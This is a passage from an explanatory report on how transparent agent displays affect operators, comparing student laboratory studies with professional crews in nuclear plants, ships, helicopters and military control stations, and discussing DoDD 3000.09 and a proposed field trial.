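Another check is to edit the written reasoning. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the reasoning is necessary to the answer if altering it changes the answer. A designer could replace "short road closed" with "short road open" and let the model continue from there. If the model still recommends the long road, the original sentence probably did not decide the route.

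Testers need to check a robot's stated error rate, like its stated confidence, against a count of actual errors. If a robot reports that its camera misses gunmen 30 per cent of the time, testers can place a role-player in each of 100 buildings and count how many it misses. Sixty misses would show that the figure is wrong, even though the robot uses it to plan. Designers would have to repeat all these checks after each update, because a retrained model can display the same sentence for a different reason.

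## From laboratory tasks to operational control stations

A display can explain an agent's reasoning accurately and still be useless to a crew that has no time to read it. Most transparency experiments cannot show whether a crew would have time, because the participants had little else to do and no experience of the work. In a 2022 review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 used non-experts, mostly students and local volunteers. Only four used experts: nuclear operators in one study, airline pilots in another and car drivers in the other two.

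### What changes at a real station

The first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* illustrates the distance between laboratory tasks and operational control stations. Undergraduates sat at a single desktop monitor and made 150 choices between two unmanned vehicles, for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. A military operator would start from the mission statement, but the researchers included one with each mission only for realism, and it had no bearing on which vehicle was right.

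| | Typical experiment | Control station | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Students with an hour or so of training | Crews who know their vehicles | Crews may already know the reasons on the screen |
| Tasks | One decision, sometimes with a lookout task | Several vehicles, radio calls and other screens | An extra panel may go unread, or distract from something urgent |
| Choices | Accept or reject, or Plan A or Plan B | Reroute, delay or send something else | Spotting a bad plan may not lead to a good one |
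| Length of use | Minutes or hours | Months | Crews may read the display faster, or stop looking at it |
| Errors | Between one and four recommendations in ten | Possibly one in a hundred or fewer | Crews may stop checking |
| Consequences | A small bonus | Lost vehicles, injuries and deaths | Crews may check more, or refuse good advice to be safe |

Some of these differences favour transparency, since a trained crew should be better at spotting a reason that makes no sense. The frequency of errors probably matters most. If an agent in operational use made three recommendations a day and erred once in a hundred, its operator would have one mistake to catch about every 33 days.

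The convoy experiments with RoboLeader came closer to a real control station in the number of things operators had to watch. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a screen with seven windows: a map, separate message panels for the agent and the commander, and four camera feeds. But the simulation paused for each route decision.

Some evidence suggests that transparency also helps people who have to act, not just approve a plan. In two studies that van de Merwe and colleagues review, participants supervised unmanned aircraft and flew them around hazards by hand. The more transparent aircraft reported what they could still do, for example by prompting the operator to control altitude and speed while the aircraft followed the flight path. Participants had better awareness and a lower workload with these reports, and began evasive manoeuvres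 sooner. The review does not list the participants as experts.

Running similar tests on novices and experts can show whether expertise matters, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did this in a programme on control-room work. *Novices as models of expert operators* explains that the researchers used college students because trained operators were hard to recruit, and gave them simplified versions of the tasks and screens. After three experiments with novices, the team tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator, and the NRC describes the novice findings as "further validated". The programme studied performance and workload on common control-room tasks, so it supports using students for some questions but does not show whether students respond to an agent's reasons as experts would.

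### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

The most demanding professional tests come from Skraaning and Jamieson, who ran three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators of nuclear plants. The first two concerned automation that looks after individual parts of a plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe the main types:

- Interlocks block actions in situations where they would be dangerous.
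- Controllers regulate values such as temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep values within set operating limits.
- Protections do the same for safety-critical limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

This kind of automation can act without the crew noticing. If a pump stops, the crew may not know whether it failed or an interlock stopped it. The transparent interface marked automatic activity beside the relevant component, added detailed displays for controllers and programs, and reported the automation's activities in speech and on screen.

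In the third experiment, one system ran the whole plant through a cold start-up while the crew supervised. Separate displays showed the current part of the sequence, what the system had done, what it would do next and any alerts. The comparison below is based on the account by van de Merwe and colleagues.

| Effect of the transparent displays | Automation of components | Automation of the whole plant |
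|---|---|---|
| Response to system upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the process | Better | Worse |
| Verifying system information | Better | Worse |
| Situation awareness | Better in one of two experiments | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |

The awareness gain came in the second experiment, where crews heard in spoken reports why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. Crews rated their own awareness, and those ratings may partly measure confidence, so the faster responses are more convincing evidence.

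The third experiment is more relevant to military agents, which also carry out sequences of actions while people supervise. But it changed two things at once, giving the automation more of the job and moving the information about it from the component symbols to separate screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate screens drew their attention. If so, a better layout might restore the benefit.

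Inexperience could also explain the result. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2009 simulator study, apparently the same one, in which automation took a plant from cold start-up to 50 per cent power. The operators were licensed but had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant. The study also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, so the crews had several new things to deal with. Their expertise in the job did not extend to supervising an agent, and the same would be true of soldiers with a new robot.

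The safest lesson for the operator guarding the base is that the agent's reasons should appear where the operator is already looking. A mark on the closed road on the display would show the agent's reason while the operator looks at the route, whereas a separate panel listing closures, constraints and past decisions would draw the operator's eyes away from the vehicles.

Jamieson and Skraaning give another reason for caution about applying laboratory results to control rooms. Earlier research, much of it using simpler tasks, had suggested that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. They looked for this trade-off in the 2009 data, using performance, awareness scores, video, interviews and a process expert's button presses marking when a crew seemed to have lost track. Experts judged 17 cases probable and dismissed 127. After analysing the 17,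 Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

Two other simulator experiments on automated procedures also did not show the expected pattern. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on how people handled failures. The sample was evidently small, and Jamieson and Skraaning note that most participants were engineers who worked alone, not operators in crews. These studies varied the amount of automation, not its transparency, but they show that a prediction that does well in simple tasks can do poorly in realistic ones. Predictions about transparency carry the same risk.

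### Ship navigators and an autonomous collision-avoidance system

Professional navigators gained more consistently from seeing a system's reasons. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports that the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know to avoid a collision. The researchers then developed the display in workshops with five navigators and tested it on 34.

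Van de Merwe and colleagues gave those 34 navigators 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Navigators had better situation awareness with the fuller displays, and their workload did not rise. However, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and was about to do when the display showed its reasoning.

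Complex traffic lowered navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension with every display. With the fuller displays, however, it no longer reduced their understanding of the system's reasoning. The displayed reasons therefore seem to have helped in the harder situations, where navigators would find it most difficult to work them out unaided.

The extra reading time may be harmless on a ship that has ten minutes before it needs to turn, but it is a problem for a drone operator who has ten seconds to act. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical uses. One option is to show the planned turn first and put the reasoning where the navigator can reach it immediately.

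The navigators' task was to interpret what the system displayed, so the experiment cannot show how many would have overruled an unsafe manoeuvre, or whether a good explanation would have led more of them to accept a wrong turn.

### A helicopter crew with unmanned aircraft

The SAT model has also been applied in a military cockpit simulator outside the United States. *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that helps a helicopter crew manage aircraft systems and plan multi-vehicle missions. The transparent version added symbols for the events that had prompted the agent to intervene, the outcomes it expected and its uncertainties.

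Situation awareness and performance improved, though Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the gain in awareness appeared when researchers questioned participants about the situation, but not when participants rated their own awareness. Participants also took less time to judge whether the agent's plans were valid. The trust measures suggested that participants saw the agent as more human, but this does not show that they relied on it at the right moments.

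Although the system is for helicopter crews, the 2022 review does not include this study among the four with expert participants. The result is therefore better evidence that the SAT model works for a complicated task than that it works for military pilots.

Trained military helicopter pilots did try a related system. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe an "associate system" that acts as an additional crew member. In a two-seat transport helicopter, the commander normally manages the mission while the other pilot flies. When the commander also directs unmanned aircraft, they have to follow events in several places, and the other pilot takes on more of the work aboard the helicopter.

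The associate system compares the tasks in the mission plan with what the crew is doing, which it infers from sources such as button presses, control movements, gaze and speech. It then estimates the mental demands of current and future tasks in eight categories, such as reading, listening and using the hands, and checks for conflicts between tasks that need the same resources. A neglected task, a predicted peak in workload or a critical event can trigger help.

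The system gives the crew as little help as possible. It first points out the task on a cockpit display. If the task would overload the crew, it offers a solution the crew can accept with one button, or increases the automation. It takes over a task only when the crew cannot cope and the risk is high. For example, if the crew has forgotten the landing check, the system can configure the aircraft for landing, add this to a list of tasks it has taken over and announce it aloud.

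The announcement and list are a sensible use of transparency in a busy cockpit. When a change happens, the announcement alerts pilots who might otherwise miss it, and those too busy to listen can check the list afterward. In the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's study of 24 aviators, comprehension was worst when automation took over tasks without their approval, so an announcement of this kind might have helped.

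Brand and Schulte evaluated the complete system and analysed situations in which it prevented or corrected pilots' errors. This tests whether the assistance is useful, but does not separate the effects of the announcement or the list from those of the automation. The developers also ran the evaluation themselves. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, also tested a planning agent with military pilots. The agent helps a crew decide how to fit other users' requests for an unmanned aircraft into its own mission, which is closer to the open choices of real operations than choosing between Plan A and Plan B.

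### Complete stations and military exercises

The full IMPACT station raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because its ready-made plays gave operators far more to work with than the students who chose between two plans. Good performance might come from the plays, even if nobody read the agent's reasons. Comparing the full station with an older one can show which to buy, but measuring what the reasons add requires testing the same station with and without them.

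Allied IMPACT, a later version, combined work from several countries. Operators used it to direct unmanned land, sea and air vehicles during the Autonomous Warrior exercise at Jervis Bay, Australia, in November 2018. Such an exercise is a good test of whether vehicles, radios and software from different countries work together, but researchers can learn little from it about reliance unless someone records which recommendations were wrong and how operators responded.

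An allied station also has to suit people from different cultures. Chen describes a 2020 study of people in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey who worked with a planning agent. The effect of transparency on how often people followed the agent's recommendations depended on culture. Participants from Taiwan, which the researchers associated with a culture of "face", were more inclined to accept advice from an agent that explained little. Chen concludes that moving an agent between cultures may require changes to the interface and training. A display that corrects overreliance in one country's crews might therefore have a weaker or stronger effect in another's.

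The Army has also put soldiers at prototype stations for robotic combat vehicles. In a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers controlled robotic surrogates from modified Bradley fighting vehicles. Soldiers in these trials can find problems that students would miss, such as a symbol that means something else on another Army screen. Their opinions are a weaker guide to whether a display improves decisions, since students in one experiment were best at choosing vehicle plans with the display they rated least usable.

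In a 2021 presentation, Chen, one of the SAT model's developers, concluded from research based on the model that more transparency leads to "better operator performance without increases in workload". That fits several of the Army's experiments with students, but it is too strong as a forecast for control stations, given the worse detection of deviations in the third nuclear experiment. The same presentation lists generating explanations in real time, and the effect of this on workload, as open problems.

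Decisions about military stations may come before that research is done. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the memo's guidance came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the new command. A command responsible for autonomous warfare could help by asking every supplier of drone-control or battle-management software for the same evidence. A claim that one person can direct 50 drones, for instance, describes how many vehicles the software can handle, but a buyer would also want to know how many of the software's bad plans that person catches while directing them.

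### What Directive 3000.09 asks of an interface

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators". For example, it should clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also provide "transparent feedback" on the system's status.

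The earlier policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was worded slightly differently. It also required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, but did not include the example. It required "traceable feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

A separate clause in the 2023 text requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out that the requirement is new. He connects it with the rise of deep learning, whose systems are often hard to explain, and with the department's ethical principles for AI.

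In SAT terms, the interface clause mostly calls for Level 1 information, plus a division of tasks between person and machine. It does not expressly call for reasons or predictions on the operator's screen. The explainability clause may not fill that gap, because its "relevant personnel" could be engineers or investigators who study the system after a mission. A weapon could meet that clause by keeping good records, without giving its operator the reasons for a recommendation.

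The requirements also cover only part of the field. The interface clause concerns decisions to engage targets, so it would not apply to a robot that only carries water or an agent that only plans patrol routes. The boundary of the policy is also in dispute. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

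A display would clearly fail the interface clause if, for example, trained operators could not tell whether they or the system would fire. For less obvious failures, the clause sets no threshold, such as a number of operators, a time limit or a share of errors they must catch. When it announced the update, the Department of Defense said that weapons must demonstrate their performance and suitability "under realistic conditions". That requirement applies to the weapon system, which could perform well overall even if the display did not help.

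Skraaning and colleagues describe P7001, a project of the engineering association IEEE to set "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for five groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Checking a system against these levels could establish whether it provides the right information, but someone would still have to test whether operators make better decisions with it.

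The department could write a test of that kind without changing the directive. Suppose it required trained operators to reject at least 70 per cent of wrong recommendations, and evaluators presented 90 wrong ones among many that were right. Rejecting 63 would meet the 70 per cent requirement exactly, but operators with a slightly lower true rate could easily do that by luck. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their true rate was above 70 per cent, the operators would have to reject at least 71, assuming the decisions were independent. The test would also need to limit how many right recommendations they could reject, because otherwise operators could pass by rejecting everything.

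### Which laboratory findings hold for professionals

The evidence from professionals supports some laboratory findings well and leaves the most important one open.

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from professionals | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller displays improve awareness | Navigators improved, as did nuclear crews in one of three experiments | Repeated, but not for all automation |
| Workload ratings do not rise | No rise among navigators, and a fall among nuclear crews when automation ran single components | Repeated |
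| Reasons can take longer to read | Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions | Repeated |
| People check a more transparent agent less | Airline pilots verified proposed diversions less | Repeated |
| More information about automation improves performance | Nuclear crews did better with automated components but detected fewer deviations with plant-wide automation | Reversed in one experiment |
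| Confidence labels bring no overall gain | Instructor pilots with the aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls | Different result in a different task |
| Reasons help people reject wrong vehicle plans | The nuclear and navigation experiments did not test this | Open |
| Benefits last as users gain experience | These experiments did not follow crews over months | Open |

The workload result is the best supported because it holds for people who know what a heavy workload feels like, though it still depends largely on ratings.

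In the airline study, pilots acted as ground operators who had to find another landing site for an aircraft, and an automated planner recommended where to go. The pilots verified the planner's recommendations less when it was more transparent. Students in the calculator experiment by Loft and co-workers also checked less, so expertise does not seem to prevent this reduction in checking.

The reversal in the nuclear simulator is the strongest reason not to apply the student results directly. The crews were licensed, the setting was realistic, and the automation ran a long sequence of actions, as a military agent does. But this was one experiment with separate screens and unfamiliar automation, so it shows only that transparency can fail with professionals.

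We cannot yet tell from these studies how many wrong plans a military crew would catch if the screen showed the agent's reasons. The students' gain in correct rejections could be smaller among crews who know their vehicles, or larger because crews know more things that the agent does not. The experiments with nuclear crews and navigators do not favour either possibility.

### A trial with crews at their own stations

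A field trial could answer this during ordinary training. It should use crews who have worked with a planning agent for at least a month, so that the novelty has worn off. Each crew would use two versions of its usual screen, with researchers randomizing the order each day. One version would show the agent's plan and the expected arrival time. The other would add one line giving the agent's main reason, beside the part of the map it concerns. Crews could open further details in both.

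The agent would make its own recommendations, and researchers would cause a few errors in two ways. In some missions they would radio an update to the crew, such as news that the short road is open, but withhold it from the agent. In others they would feed the agent a false vehicle position that the crew could detect only by comparing it with a camera view. Before the trial, the researchers should predict that the displayed reason will help with the first kind of error and do little for the second. If crews improved equally on both, the displayed reason might just be making them more alert.

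Experts with full information would judge each recommendation without knowing what the crew had decided. The vehicles would keep moving while the crew decided, with safety officers ready to stop them. Researchers would count hits and correct rejections, and record whether the crew's replacement plan was sound, when the vehicle arrived and how many radio calls the crew missed. They would compare the first weeks with the last to see whether crews had stopped reading the line.

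Such a trial would take a long time because errors are rare. Suppose crews reject 55 per cent of wrong plans without the reason and 75 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 90 wrong recommendations on each version, or 180 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the agent were wrong one time in 20, that would take 3,600 recommendations, or 60 days for twenty crews each receiving three a day. If the agent were wrong in three missions out of eight, as in the student plan-choice experiment, 480 would be enough, but the crews would have far more reason to check. The real number could be higher because decisions by the same crew tend to resemble each other.

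The trial would also have to measure small changes in hits. Each version would produce about 1,710 correct recommendations and 90 wrong ones. Raising correct rejections from 55 to 75 per cent would catch 18 more bad plans, but if hits fell by one percentage point, crews would reject 17 more good ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the bad plans would have done, so the crews' commanders should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before anyone sees the results.
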